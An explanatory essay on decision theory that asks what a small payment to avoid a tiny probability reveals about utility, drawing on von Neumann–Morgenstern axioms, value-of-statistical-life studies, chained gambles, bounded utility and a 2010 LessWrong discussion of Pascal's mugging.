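# Inferring Very Large Utilities from Small Payments to Avoid Improbable Events

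## What does a choice say about the size of a utility?

Economists and decision theorists treat a person's choices under risk as evidence of how good or bad various outcomes are for that person. Somebody who buys a smoke detector pays a small, certain sum to make an unlikely death less likely, and an economist can use the price and the change in risk to estimate how bad that death would be for the buyer. The same calculation is mathematically possible however small the probability is, but at very small probabilities it produces figures so large that it is hard to know what they measure.

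Suppose a person pays five dollars to remove a 10^-500 chance of some terrible event X. (A fair coin lands heads 1,661 times in a row with about that probability.) If this person chooses as expected utility theory requires, X must be at least 10^500 times as bad for them as losing the five dollars. We can calculate this without knowing what X is. The case comes from a December 2010 discussion in the comments under komponisto's *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010) on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. Whether the inference is good depends partly on what kind of quantity it gives us, and the everyday sense of "utility" is a poor guide to that.

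### Utility as a summary of choices

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern defined utility in 1947 in terms of a person's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They required these preferences to meet four conditions. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Continuity means that if the person ranks B between A and C, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between getting B for sure and a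 gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they had assigned every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The person doesn't have to calculate anything or be aware of the numbers. One way to build the scale is to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Suppose the person can have either an outcome in between or a gamble that yields the best outcome or the worst. The utility of the outcome in between is the probability of getting the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between the two options. Utilities therefore consist only of facts about which gambles a person would take. Von Neumann and Morgenstern more or less conceded this when they wrote that they had practically defined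 utility as the thing whose expectation it is legitimate to calculate.

Continuity bears most directly on the puzzle. Let A be the event X, B the loss of five dollars, and C the person's present situation. The axiom then implies that there is some chance of X small enough that the person would be indifferent between running it and losing five dollars. The axiom sets no lower limit on that chance, so 10^-500 is as admissible as one in a thousand. It does exclude a person who would give up five dollars to remove any chance of X, however small, because X would then be infinitely worse for that person than losing the money. Theorists often defend the other three axioms by showing that a person who violates them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. They usually give no such defence of continuity. It serves to keep infinitely large and infinitely small utilities out of the theory,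 though one may reasonably find vast but finite utilities almost as hard to accept.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the person's choices unchanged. So "X has a utility of minus 10^500" means nothing on its own. In the 2010 thread, a commenter called ata raised this point against a proposal to compare an outcome's utility with the number of bits it takes to describe it, since the two have no common unit and utilities can be rescaled freely.

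Although the ratio of two utilities depends on the scale used, the ratio of two differences in utility does not. The same is true of temperature. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 104, so the rises are 36 and 18 degrees, and the first is still twice the second. For utility, the useful differences are drops from the chooser's present situation. The disutility of X, written D(X), is therefore defined as how far the utility of X lies below that of the present situation. It is measured in dollar units, where one dollar unit is the disutility of losing one dollar at the chooser's present wealth.

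A small gamble shows how to measure such a ratio. A cyclist can leave a bicycle in a guarded rack for two dollars or on the street for nothing, where the chance of theft is 1 in 100. Suppose the cyclist is exactly indifferent. Then the two options have equal expected utility:

u(two dollars poorer) = 0.99 × u(present situation) + 0.01 × u(bicycle stolen)

Subtracting both sides from u(present situation) leaves

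D(losing two dollars) = 0.01 × D(theft)

so the theft is 100 times as bad as losing two dollars, or about 200 dollar units. Any constant added to the utilities cancels in the subtraction, and any multiplier appears on both sides. The 100 is therefore a real feature of the cyclist's preferences.

A loss of 200 dollar units is 200 times as bad as losing one dollar, which is not necessarily as bad as losing $200. A person short of money may find losing $200 far more than 200 times as bad as losing one dollar. The size of the unit also depends on how much money the person has. jsteinhardt, the commenter who put forward the 10^-500 case, granted that the disutility of losing five dollars depends on one's income and savings. The distinction between units and dollars hardly matters for the bicycle, but it matters a good deal for X, because nobody has 5 × 10^500 dollars to lose and the inference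 does not require that anybody does.

Utility in this sense is not an amount of feeling either. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used the word for pleasure and the absence of pain. Economists now call that experienced utility, and call the kind inferred from choices decision utility. A theft worth 200 dollar units need not hurt 200 times as much as losing a dollar. In the thread under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, jsteinhardt complained that people use the same word for the function whose existence the theorem guarantees and for an intuitive measure of how much one wants something, though the theorem gives no reason to expect the two to agree. The figure of 10^500 seems absurd partly because people picture it as an amount of suffering.

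Utility in this sense is also separate from moral value. A lottery's outcomes may include the deaths of strangers, and an altruist's concern for them enters the altruist's utility function just as any other preference does. But the function describes what that person would choose, which may differ from what they ought to choose, and the theorem gives no way to compare one person's units with another's. Even if someone's payment does imply a disutility of 5 × 10^500 dollar units, we can't conclude from it what anyone else should give up to prevent the event.

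### From choices to preferences

Economists inferred preferences from behaviour before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of the consumer on purchases alone, without appealing to utility in the buyer's head. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when another was affordable, the first is *revealed preferred* to the second, and a consistent shopper will not choose the second on another occasion when the first is affordable. Hendrik Houthakker later strengthened this condition. Beck (2024) recounts that for any buyer who satisfies both men's conditions, there is a utility function that yields demand satisfying the same conditions. The theory Samuelson had meant to build without utility therefore has the same observable consequences as one that assumes it.

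Unlike a shopper who can see what is in the basket, someone choosing under risk acts on a belief about how likely each outcome is, and an observer who gets that belief wrong will get the preference wrong too. If the cyclist thinks the chance of theft is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 100, indifference at two dollars puts the theft at 20 dollar units instead of 200, though the observer sees the same payment. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) therefore distinguishes *risk*, where a known device such as an experimenter's randomiser fixes the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where the observer has to infer them along with the preferences. For example, a cautious investor who arranges to have more money in one state of the world than in another must either think the first state likelier or face a lower price for money in it, and an observer can't tell which from the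 holdings alone.

*Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear, that economists should abandon it, and that the demand to do without unobservable mental states was mistaken from the start. A weaker conclusion is enough here, namely that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with the chooser's beliefs. When the five dollars buy protection against 1,661 heads in a row, the payer can calculate the probability, provided they trust the coin. In nearly any other setting, somebody has to estimate the 10^-500, and it is hard to be confident in such an estimate.

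Applied economists make the inference routinely, with much larger probabilities. Their basic quantity is *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Dividing willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death by the size of the cut gives the *value of a statistical life*. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains the idea with an example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Each of 100,000 people would pay, on average, $100 to reduce their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. One fewer of them would then die, on average, and together they would pay

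$100 × 100,000 = $10 million

to bring that about. The agency's own default figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Much of the evidence behind such figures consists of comparisons between wages in riskier and safer jobs, and purchases of car safety equipment and smoke detectors can serve the same purpose.

EPA's $10 million is an observed rate of exchange between money and small risks. The agency warns that it is not what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and it proposed replacing the name because it sounded too much like a price on a life. The risk reductions from its regulations range up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and its proposed unit, the "micro-risk", is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The probability in the puzzle is 10^494 times smaller than a micro-risk.

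Comparing the two cases helps show what a decision utility of this size would commit a person to. Suppose one of the 100,000, who would pay at most $100, also pays five dollars to remove a 10^-500 chance of X. For this person, the disutility of death is about 10 million dollar units and that of X is at least 5 × 10^500. Now raise the chance of X to 10^-490, which is still far too small to mean anything to anyone. Its expected disutility is at least 50 billion dollar units, about 5,000 times that of death. If the person is consistent, they must accept certain death to remove this chance. The enormous number is therefore a claim about other choices the same person would make. This implication gives an observer some reason to doubt that the five-dollar payment measures the disutility of X, as the theory assumes.

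### Pascal's mugging and the discussion of 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) had already combined a very small probability with a very large utility in a thought experiment. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the simulation you live in to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but there is some probability that the threat is real. Even if that probability had enough zeros after the decimal point to fill the Bible before its first nonzero digit, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give an enormous number of expected deaths. An expected-utility maximiser who cares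 about each of those lives equally would therefore seem obliged to pay.

Yudkowsky traced the problem to how briefly one can specify a huge number. On one formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He worried about an artificial intelligence that followed such a rule literally, whereas a person would dismiss the threat. He had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money. The problem differs from Pascal's original wager on the existence of God because the stakes are finite. One can answer Pascal that rival gods offer equally infinite rewards, which cancel out, but finite stakes cancel only if the tiny probabilities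 match exactly. Some readers replied that they do match, since the stranger might just as well kill the people *because* one paid. Others answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and that with stakes this large even a small difference in probability prevents them from cancelling. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's Mugging*, retold the story as a short dialogue for the philosophy journal *Analysis*.

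komponisto's post went up on 10 December 2010 and drew 159 comments. It began from a reformulation by Nick Tarleton, in which the mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility by the victim's own utility function instead of that many deaths. This blocks one way out, which Michael Vassar had suggested, of counting any number of identical lives as no more valuable than one. komponisto's own idea, in brief, was that an outcome so bad would also have to be enormously complicated, and improbable for that reason.

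Much of the thread then turned into an argument about small probabilities in general. Scott Alexander, a blogger, tried to put a dollar value on the stakes by having the mugger threaten to destroy the universe. He assumed 50 quadrillion sentient beings, a further billion generations of them, and $100,000 for each life, which makes 5 × 10^30 dollars. This is smaller than the value the five-dollar payment implies for X by a factor of 10^470. He and David Gerard then argued about whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, might destroy the Earth. Alexander deferred to an estimate of 1 in 50 million by the astronomer Martin Rees, while Gerard put the chance at no more than 1 in 3 × 10^22. The two figures differ by a factor of 600 trillion, so an observer who tried to infer how bad either man thought the end of the world would be from his lack of worry would need to know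 which figure he believed.

The 10^-500 case arose in an exchange between jsteinhardt and komponisto. jsteinhardt began with a probability of 10^-100, moved to 10^-500, and maintained that no event is so bad that anyone would pay five dollars to prevent that small a chance of it. komponisto would not rule such events out. A third participant, whose account LessWrong now displays only as "anonymous", then argued that if X is a terrible thing with probability 10^-500, paying five dollars to prevent it means "by revealed preference" that |U(X)| exceeds 5 × 10^500. This inequality has a definite meaning only under the conventions set out above, with the present situation as zero and the dollar unit as the unit. It also stretches Samuelson's term "revealed preference", since the choice was imagined and nobody in the thread had paid anything. The same commenter had opened by cautioning that people's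 preferences shift from minute to minute and that people are very bad at computing probabilities, so it would be better to speak of a utility function that approximates a person's preferences than of the one that person has.

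## How does a small payment yield a very large utility?

One comparison of expected utilities and one division lead from a five-dollar payment to a disutility of 5 × 10^500 dollar units. Let w be the person's wealth, c the price of protection and p the probability of X. Write u(w) for the utility of the present situation, and u(w − c) for the utility of the same situation with c dollars less. If the person pays, X can't happen, and the result is u(w − c) for certain. If the person keeps the money, X happens with probability p. Since X lies D(X) below the present situation, the expected utility of keeping the money is

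(1 − p) × u(w) + p × [u(w) − D(X)] = u(w) − p × D(X)

An expected-utility maximiser pays only if paying is at least as good as this:

u(w − c) ≥ u(w) − p × D(X)

Rearranging gives

D(X) ≥ [u(w) − u(w − c)] / p

The expression in square brackets is the disutility of losing c. For five dollars, this is about five dollar units, because for most people the fifth dollar lost matters hardly more than the first. The lower bound on D(X) is therefore roughly c/p, and 5 divided by 10^-500 is 5 × 10^500. If each further dollar lost matters at least as much as the one before, the disutility of losing five dollars is at least five dollar units, so D(X) is at least c/p and the approximation does not overstate the lower bound.

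The table applies the formula to a five-dollar payment at four probabilities.

| Probability of X that $5 removes | Run of heads with about that probability | Least D(X), in dollar units |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 13 | 5 × 10^4 |
| 10^-9 | 30 | 5 × 10^9 |
| 10^-100 | 332 | 5 × 10^100 |
| 10^-500 | 1,661 | 5 × 10^500 |

The top row is close to everyday practice. According to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a policy typically lowers each affected person's risk of dying by about 1 in 10,000 in a year. For a person whose own death is 10 million dollar units below the present, as in the Environmental Protection Agency's example, the lower bound is 1/200 of a death in the top row and 500 deaths in the second. The payment is the same in every row, so only the change in probability makes the bound grow. Paying $50 instead of $5 would multiply the last figure by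 10, while an observer's error of a factor of 10^20 in the probability would make the figure wrong by that same factor.

### Payments, refusals and indifference prices

A payment gives only a lower bound because the person might have paid more. *Valuing Human Impact of Natural Disasters* makes the same point about purchases in real markets, where a buyer's willingness to pay is at least the price. If the person declines to pay c, the inequality turns round, and D(X) is at most the disutility of losing c divided by p. jsteinhardt used a refusal in this way in the comments under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*. If somebody won't pay five dollars to remove a 10^-100 chance of X, then X is less than 10^100 times as bad as losing the five dollars. (jsteinhardt went further and argued that a person who would refuse for *every* X has a bounded utility function, that is, one with a limit that no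 outcome can pass.)

A payment and a refusal together put bounds on the disutility of an event. If someone would pay $5 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad fall, but would not pay $8, the disutility of the fall is between about 50,000 and 80,000 dollar units. To replace these bounds with an equality, the observer has to find the price at which the person is indifferent between paying and keeping the risk. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* uses this kind of indifference to define the value of a statistical life, and treats the usual division of price by risk as an approximation for small changes.

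Given an equality, one can also run the calculation backwards to predict a price. *Payment in challenge studies*, which discusses what to pay volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect, considers a hypothetical trial with a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Multiplying that risk by an American value of a statistical life of $9.6 million gives an extra payment of $96 for the risk. The same multiplication shows how sharply a person with an enormous D(X) would have to respond to changes in probability. If D(X) is exactly 5 × 10^500, the person should pay up to $5 at a probability of 10^-500, about $50 at 10^-499 and about $5,000 at 10^-497.

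Most protection reduces a risk without removing it. Suppose that paying c cuts the probability of X from p1 to p2. Someone who pays then has expected utility u(w − c) − p2 × D(X), and someone who doesn't has u(w) − p1 × D(X). The payment therefore shows that

D(X) ≥ [u(w) − u(w − c)] / (p1 − p2)

*Value of statistical life year in extreme poverty* reports a survey in rural Burkina Faso, where most respondents could not read. Interviewers asked some of them what they would pay each year to lower a 5% risk of death permanently to 3%. A single payment of $5 for a reduction of that size would imply a disutility of at least 5/0.02, or 250 dollar units. The formula assumes that X is equally bad whether or not one has paid. If X is death and the dead have no use for money, the payment is a loss only if the payer survives, so one should multiply the lower bound by 1 − p2. This lowers the bound by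 3% in the Burkina Faso case and by a negligible amount at the probabilities in the puzzle.

For a given payment, the lower bound on D(X) depends only on the difference between p1 and p2. A person who pays five dollars to reduce the chance of X from 1 in 10,000 by 10^-500 shows the same lower bound as a person who pays five dollars to remove a 10^-500 chance entirely. The 10^-500 case therefore requires only a payment for an almost imperceptible change in probability, even if X itself is not almost impossible.

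### The range of disutilities that money can measure

The least a person can pay is a cent, and the most is their total wealth, w. At a given probability p, if D(X) is below 0.01/p, the person won't pay even a cent, and an observer learns only that D(X) is below that threshold. If D(X) is above about w/p, the person pays everything they own, and the observer learns only that D(X) is above that threshold. Since $1 million is 10^8 cents, a person with $1 million can express disutilities across eight powers of ten.

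This is enough for ordinary risks. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the range runs from 1,000 to 100 billion dollar units, which includes a death valued at 10 million. To measure a disutility of 10^500, however, the observer has to pick a probability between about 10^-502 and 10^-494. These are roughly the chances of tossing 1,668 and 1,641 heads in a row. A consistent person with that disutility would pay a million dollars to remove a risk as improbable as the shorter run, but only one cent if the run were 27 heads longer.

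An observer could find the right range in about six questions. About 63 ranges of this width cover everything from 1 to 10^500, and the observer could start in the middle and halve the remaining stretch after each answer. This works only if the person's answers follow the probability, and there is much evidence that people's answers to questions about far larger probabilities do not.

The upper limit of w/p treats losing the whole fortune as w times as bad as losing one dollar, but it is surely worse than that. Economists usually assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility the more one has, so the last dollars lost matter most. *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions* (Thomas and Vaughan, 2015) discusses several curves with this shape, including the logarithm, which the UK Treasury recommends. For a person with $1 million and logarithmic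 utility, falling to a single dollar costs about 13.8 million dollar units, so the top of the range rises about fourteenfold. A steeper curve, u(w) = −1/w, puts the same fall at about 10^12 dollar units. The highest disutility one can measure thus depends a great deal on how bad it is to have almost nothing, which small purchases do not reveal, though even the steeper curve adds only six powers of ten.

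Offering compensation might avoid the limit set by the person's wealth. The observer asks for the smallest sum the person would take to *accept* an added probability p of X. The interviewers in Burkina Faso asked the rest of their participants this version of the question, and they named a sum for a risk that rose from 3% to 5%. Compensation reverses the inference, so accepting the money gives an upper bound on D(X) and refusing it gives a lower bound. Refusing an offer of five dollars in exchange for a 10^-500 chance of X implies a disutility of about 5 × 10^500 or more, as does paying five dollars to avoid that chance.

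One can imagine offering any sum, but because of diminishing marginal utility, large sums add surprisingly little utility. With logarithmic utility and $1 million to start with, a gain of 10 million dollar-units takes about $22 billion. With u(w) = −1/w, no sum provides a gain of more than 1 million, though a loss could reach 10^12, so compensation measures a far narrower range of utilities than payment does. In either case, the observer still needs a probability of nearly the right size, so asking for compensation does not remove the need for probabilities like 10^-500.

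### Chaining ordinary gambles

There is another way to reach a large disutility, which is to get there in several steps with moderate probabilities at each. The basic question, the *standard gamble*, is the one behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, with a certain outcome on one side and a gamble between a better and a worse one on the other. Suppose a patient has an injury that will last a year. A treatment would cure it at once, but with probability π it would kill the patient. If π is the greatest risk the patient would accept, then

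D(injury) = π × D(death)

and death is 1/π times as bad as the injury. The patient can put a price on avoiding the injury for certain, so no tiny probability enters at that step either. Somebody who would pay $10,000 to avoid the injury and would risk at most a 1-in-100 chance of death to cure it puts death at about $10,000 × 100, or 1 million dollar units, if the payment is small relative to their wealth.

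*On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* (Carthy, Chilton and colleagues, 1998) used such a chain to value deaths on British roads. People asked directly about small changes in the risk of a fatal accident tended to name much the same sum whatever the size of the change. The chain was meant to break the trade-off between wealth and the risk of death into steps that people could think about. It linked contingent valuation, which asks people in a survey what they would pay for something, to a standard gamble.

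The team first asked what respondents would pay for a quick and complete cure for a given injury, and what compensation would make up for suffering it. From the two answers, and an assumed curve for the utility of wealth, they estimated how bad the injury was in terms of money at the respondent's present wealth. This is in effect the dollar unit, in pounds. The gamble came next, in a modified form. Respondents imagined that they would die without treatment and could choose between two treatments. One had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing and killing them, and otherwise left them with the injury. The other restored normal health if it worked, but had a higher chance p of killing them. The respondent named the p at which the two seemed equally good. Then

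0.001 × D(death) + 0.999 × D(injury) = p × D(death)

and so

D(death) / D(injury) = 0.999 / (p − 0.001)

The modification adds some risk to both options, because people seem to give extra weight to certainty. When Michael Jones-Lee and others used the plain gamble in 1995, more than half of their respondents refused to run any risk of death to cure some of the injuries. In the new study, about a tenth still refused. The median risk that respondents accepted was about 1 in 100, which makes death roughly 110 times as bad as the injury.

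The survey was small but has had a large influence. The Health and Safety Executive's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* records that the team collected the data from 167 people in 1997, and that 135 remained after trimming. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the willingness-to-pay method behind the British figures has not changed since 1997.

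The study also tested chaining itself by adding a link. A second route to the value of a death started from the price of a milder injury, then used one gamble to compare that injury with the more serious one and another to compare the more serious one with death. Both routes would give the same value if people had stable preferences of the kind expected utility theory describes, but the longer route gave clearly higher values. About a tenth of respondents produced values so large that they raised the average to 15 to 30 times that of the shorter route.

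Thomas and Vaughan regard this as fatal. The data give two estimates of how each respondent trades wealth against the risk of the more serious injury, one from the price put on that injury and one through the milder injury. Thomas and Vaughan found that the two estimates barely correlated. Several members of the original team replied in 2015, acknowledging a "definite and seemingly systematic divergence" but still defending the method. Thomas and Vaughan also report that in about 30% of cases respondents would pay at least as much to avoid an injury as they would demand for suffering it. If money has diminishing marginal utility, the compensation should always be larger, so some of the problem arises before respondents reach a gamble.

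Part of the divergence arises because the formula divides by p − 0.001, which is very small for cautious respondents. Someone who answers in whole thousandths can go no lower than 2 in 1,000, which makes death 999 times as bad as the injury. On a scale of ten-thousandths, the same person might say 11 in 10,000, which raises the ratio to 9,990, although the two answers differ by less than one death in a thousand treatments. If two such ratios are multiplied together, a few cautious people can dominate the average. The Health and Safety Executive describes a similar result from a study that valued a year of life in full health. When the researchers offered risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, 28% of respondents would go no higher than 1 in 100,000, which implied values above £1 million a year. In a later study with more gradual steps, only 3–5% of people refused all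 risk, compared with up to about 20% in earlier work. The agency's report still favours chaining for a new British survey, but recommends chaining as few injuries as possible.

Now consider what a chain would have to do to reach 10^500. Start with the loss of one dollar and find an outcome 10^5 times as bad, then another 10^5 times as bad as that, and so on. The ratios multiply, so 100 links give

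(10^5)^100 = 10^500

No question in this chain involves a probability below about 1 in 100,000, though that is still small enough to have caused the difficulty with the value of a life-year. The questions would be easier to answer if each link had a ratio of 100, close to what the median respondent in the road study could handle, but the chain would then need 250 links.

Errors multiply as well. If the person overstates each of the 100 ratios by 20%, the final figure is too high by a factor of 1.2^100, or about 8 × 10^7. If the errors were random and independent, many would cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of around six. The divergence in the road study was systematic, so the larger figure is more relevant, and the true error per ratio may well exceed 20%. If each link inflated the result by a factor of 15, the low end of the effect one extra link had on the averages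 in that study, 100 links would inflate it by about 10^118. (Those averages reflect a few extreme answers, so this is not a forecast for a typical person.) An error of 8 × 10^7 changes the exponent only from 500 to about 508, so the disutility is enormous either way. But an observer checking the chain against a direct question would have to ask about a probability near 10^-500, which is what the chain was meant to avoid.

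Choosing the outcomes is harder. In the road study, the injuries had to lie in a fairly narrow band of severity. The Health and Safety Executive's example is a broken finger, which many people would pay to avoid but would not risk death to cure. They would risk death to cure paraplegia, but could not afford to pay what avoiding it is worth to them. Every link in a longer chain also needs an outcome that the person understands well enough to compare with the ones before and after it. There are few such outcomes. A death worth 10 million dollar units comes before the end of the second link. Scott Alexander's price for the universe, 5 × 10^30 dollars, comes just after the sixth, if each dollar counts as one dollar unit. The person would then need 94 more outcomes, each 100,000 times as bad as the last.

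## What does a refusal to pay show?

A single refusal to pay implies a limit on how bad one outcome can be. In the comments under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, jsteinhardt argued that refusals at a probability of 10^-100 imply a single limit that applies to every outcome, and therefore a bounded utility function.

### The argument for a bound

The argument needs two premises:

1. The person maximises expected utility.
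2. No outcome is so bad that the person would pay five dollars to remove a 10^-100 chance of it.

Let X be any outcome worse than the present situation. By the second premise the person keeps the five dollars, and by the first they do this only if

10^-100 × D(X) ≤ D(losing five dollars)

Multiplying both sides by 10^100 gives an upper limit on D(X) of about 5 × 10^100 dollar units. We have assumed nothing else about X, so the same limit holds for every outcome.

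jsteinhardt's first version took X to be the worst thing that could happen. Another commenter replied that if disutilities have no limit, there is no worst thing for X to be. jsteinhardt then restated the proof for an arbitrary X, which meets the objection, and added that even a bounded function probably has no worst outcome. Disutilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reach 1, though each is larger than the last.

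The limit depends on the probability in the second premise. Someone who would refuse to pay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome, however bad, has a limit of about 5 × 10^9 dollar units. If their own death counts as a loss of 10 million units, nothing can be more than 500 times as bad for them as dying. Few people who care about others would accept that. The limit is far less restrictive at a probability of 10^-100, where it is 10^70 times Scott Alexander's price for the universe.

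A high limit on utility also may not protect a person from muggers. Suppose the worst outcomes come close to 5 × 10^100 dollar units and the person gives the mugger's threat a probability of 10^-50. The expected disutility is then about 5 × 10^50 dollar units, so the person should hand over everything they have. Manfred, another participant, noted that a person with bounded utility could still be mugged if paying had the higher expected value.

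The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, given a matching premise. Suppose there is no outcome Y so good that the person would pay five dollars for a 10^-100 chance of it. If G(Y) is how far the utility of Y lies above that of the present situation, then

10^-100 × G(Y) ≤ D(losing five dollars)

and no gain exceeds about 5 × 10^100 dollar units either.

The matching premise is necessary because a limit on how bad things can get puts no limit on how good they can get. A commenter called wedrifid illustrated this with "Pascal's Samaritan". In it, some outcome Y is infinitely good for you, and having five more dollars would raise its probability by 1 in 3↑↑↑3. The Samaritan will give you five dollars if you accept a 90% chance that the universe turns into a hell. If the hell has a finite disutility, you should take the money.

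People may also find the premise about good outcomes less compelling. HonoreDB replaced the mugger with a philanthropist who offers a choice between a five-dollar bill and 3↑↑↑↑3 units of utility produced by magic. HonoreDB thought turning down the bill was eccentric but possibly rational.

### Three patterns of choice

The second premise involves a single probability low enough that a person refuses to pay, whatever the outcome. A similar-sounding but much weaker claim is that each outcome has some probability low enough for the person to refuse. This weaker claim follows from the continuity axiom and allows disutilities to grow without limit. For example, a series of outcomes could have disutilities of 10 dollar units, 100, 1,000, and so on for ever. A consistent person refuses to pay five dollars to avoid the third outcome once its probability is below 1 in 200, and to avoid the hundredth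 once its probability is below 5 × 10^-100. These thresholds fall towards zero, so no positive probability lies below all of them.

For someone who maximises expected utility, some positive probability lies below all the thresholds if and only if disutilities are bounded. If no disutility exceeds B, the person will refuse to pay five dollars to avoid any outcome whose probability is below 5/B.

Some outcomes might also have no threshold, meaning the person would pay five dollars to avoid them at any probability above zero. No real number can represent how bad such an outcome is. For any number we try, there is a probability so small that the product of the two is less than five dollar units, and at that probability the person should have refused to pay.

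We can't always infer from a person's choices which pattern they follow. A single refusal at any positive probability shows that the outcome has a threshold. But payments at 10^-9, 10^-100 and 10^-500 don't show that it has none, because a finite disutility of 5 × 10^500 would explain all three. Similarly, refusals at 10^-100 for a thousand different outcomes don't establish a common threshold, because the person might pay for the next one. A single payment at 10^-500, like the one in the original puzzle, rules out a common threshold of 10^-100 but not one of 10^-1000.

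### Infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes

A preference without a threshold is not necessarily foolish. In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, the computer scientist Daniel Lehmann describes a patient who will die within weeks without an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there must be some chance of success at which the patient is indifferent between the operation and the remaining weeks, and below which they prefer the remaining weeks. Lehmann imagines a patient who would choose the operation at any chance of success above zero, and he sees no reason to call this patient irrational outright.

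Lehmann represents such preferences with nonstandard numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities as well as the ordinary reals. If the long life has infinite utility and the remaining weeks have finite utility, any ordinary fraction of the long life's utility outweighs that of the weeks. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann also treats two utilities as equal when their difference is infinitely small compared with the larger one. This gives up part of the independence axiom as well as continuity. For example, a patient with an even chance of a long life would not care whether the other outcome paid five dollars or nothing.

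*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) uses an example to show that one can keep independence and give up only continuity. Maggie may go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and she considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park. She always takes the gamble with the higher chance of the aquarium, and compares the chances of the park only to break ties. Her choices are orderly and easy to predict, but no assignment of real-number utilities to the three outcomes reproduces them.

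The economist Robert Aumann's argument for bounded utility shows why it matters whether a utility is infinite or merely unbounded. Aumann (1977), in *The St. Petersburg paradox*, considered a larger sacrifice than five dollars. As Lehmann summarises the argument, if there were no limit to how good outcomes could be, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that a person would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, with death otherwise. At a probability of 10^-100, the prize would have to be more than 10^100 times as far above death in utility as the long life is. Aumann found it very unreasonable to suppose that any prize could be so good.

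Lehmann finds this argument convincing against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. If the long life has infinite utility and nothing is better, the person will not give it up for a small chance at any prize. Aumann thought such a refusal reasonable.

This reply succeeds logically, but it commits the person to odd choices about money. If a long life is infinitely better than both an early death and any sum of money, the person should give up any amount they can spare to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying. People who take more dangerous jobs for higher wages don't choose this way. The reply also doesn't help against jsteinhardt. It would be worth paying five dollars to avoid a 10^-100 chance of an outcome infinitely worse than losing five dollars, so anyone who accepts jsteinhardt's second premise has already ruled out such outcomes. Aumann compared prizes with a long life,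 which left room for the life to be infinitely valuable, but jsteinhardt compared outcomes with five dollars, which hardly anyone values infinitely.

### Does the premise assume the conclusion?

komponisto complained that jsteinhardt was assuming what he wanted to prove. There is something to this, since a common threshold and a bound are equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser. Somebody who doubts that their disutilities have a limit has just as much reason to doubt that they would refuse for every possible outcome. But a valid argument can still be useful if people find its premise easier to judge than its conclusion, and one might well have a firmer opinion about handing over five dollars than about the shape of a function.

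jsteinhardt gave two reasons for accepting the premise. The first was that anyone who rejects it must be willing to pay the mugger in some case where the probability really is 10^-100. komponisto accepted that there might be such cases, but thought that outcomes so terrible would start with probabilities far below 10^-100, and that a stranger's threat would not raise them that far.

The second reason was that things with a probability of 10^-100 "don't actually happen". Taken literally, this is false, because anybody who tosses a coin 1,661 times gets a particular sequence whose probability was about 10^-500. The claim is more plausible for events specified in advance, but if a person refuses to pay because they treat the probability as zero, their refusal tells us nothing about D(X). The commenter who wrote out the "revealed preference" inequality thought it plausible both that human preferences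 are bounded and that events with a probability of 10^-500 can't happen. Each claim would follow from ultrafinitism, the view that sufficiently large numbers don't exist, but the commenter added that nobody yet knew whether the claims were true.

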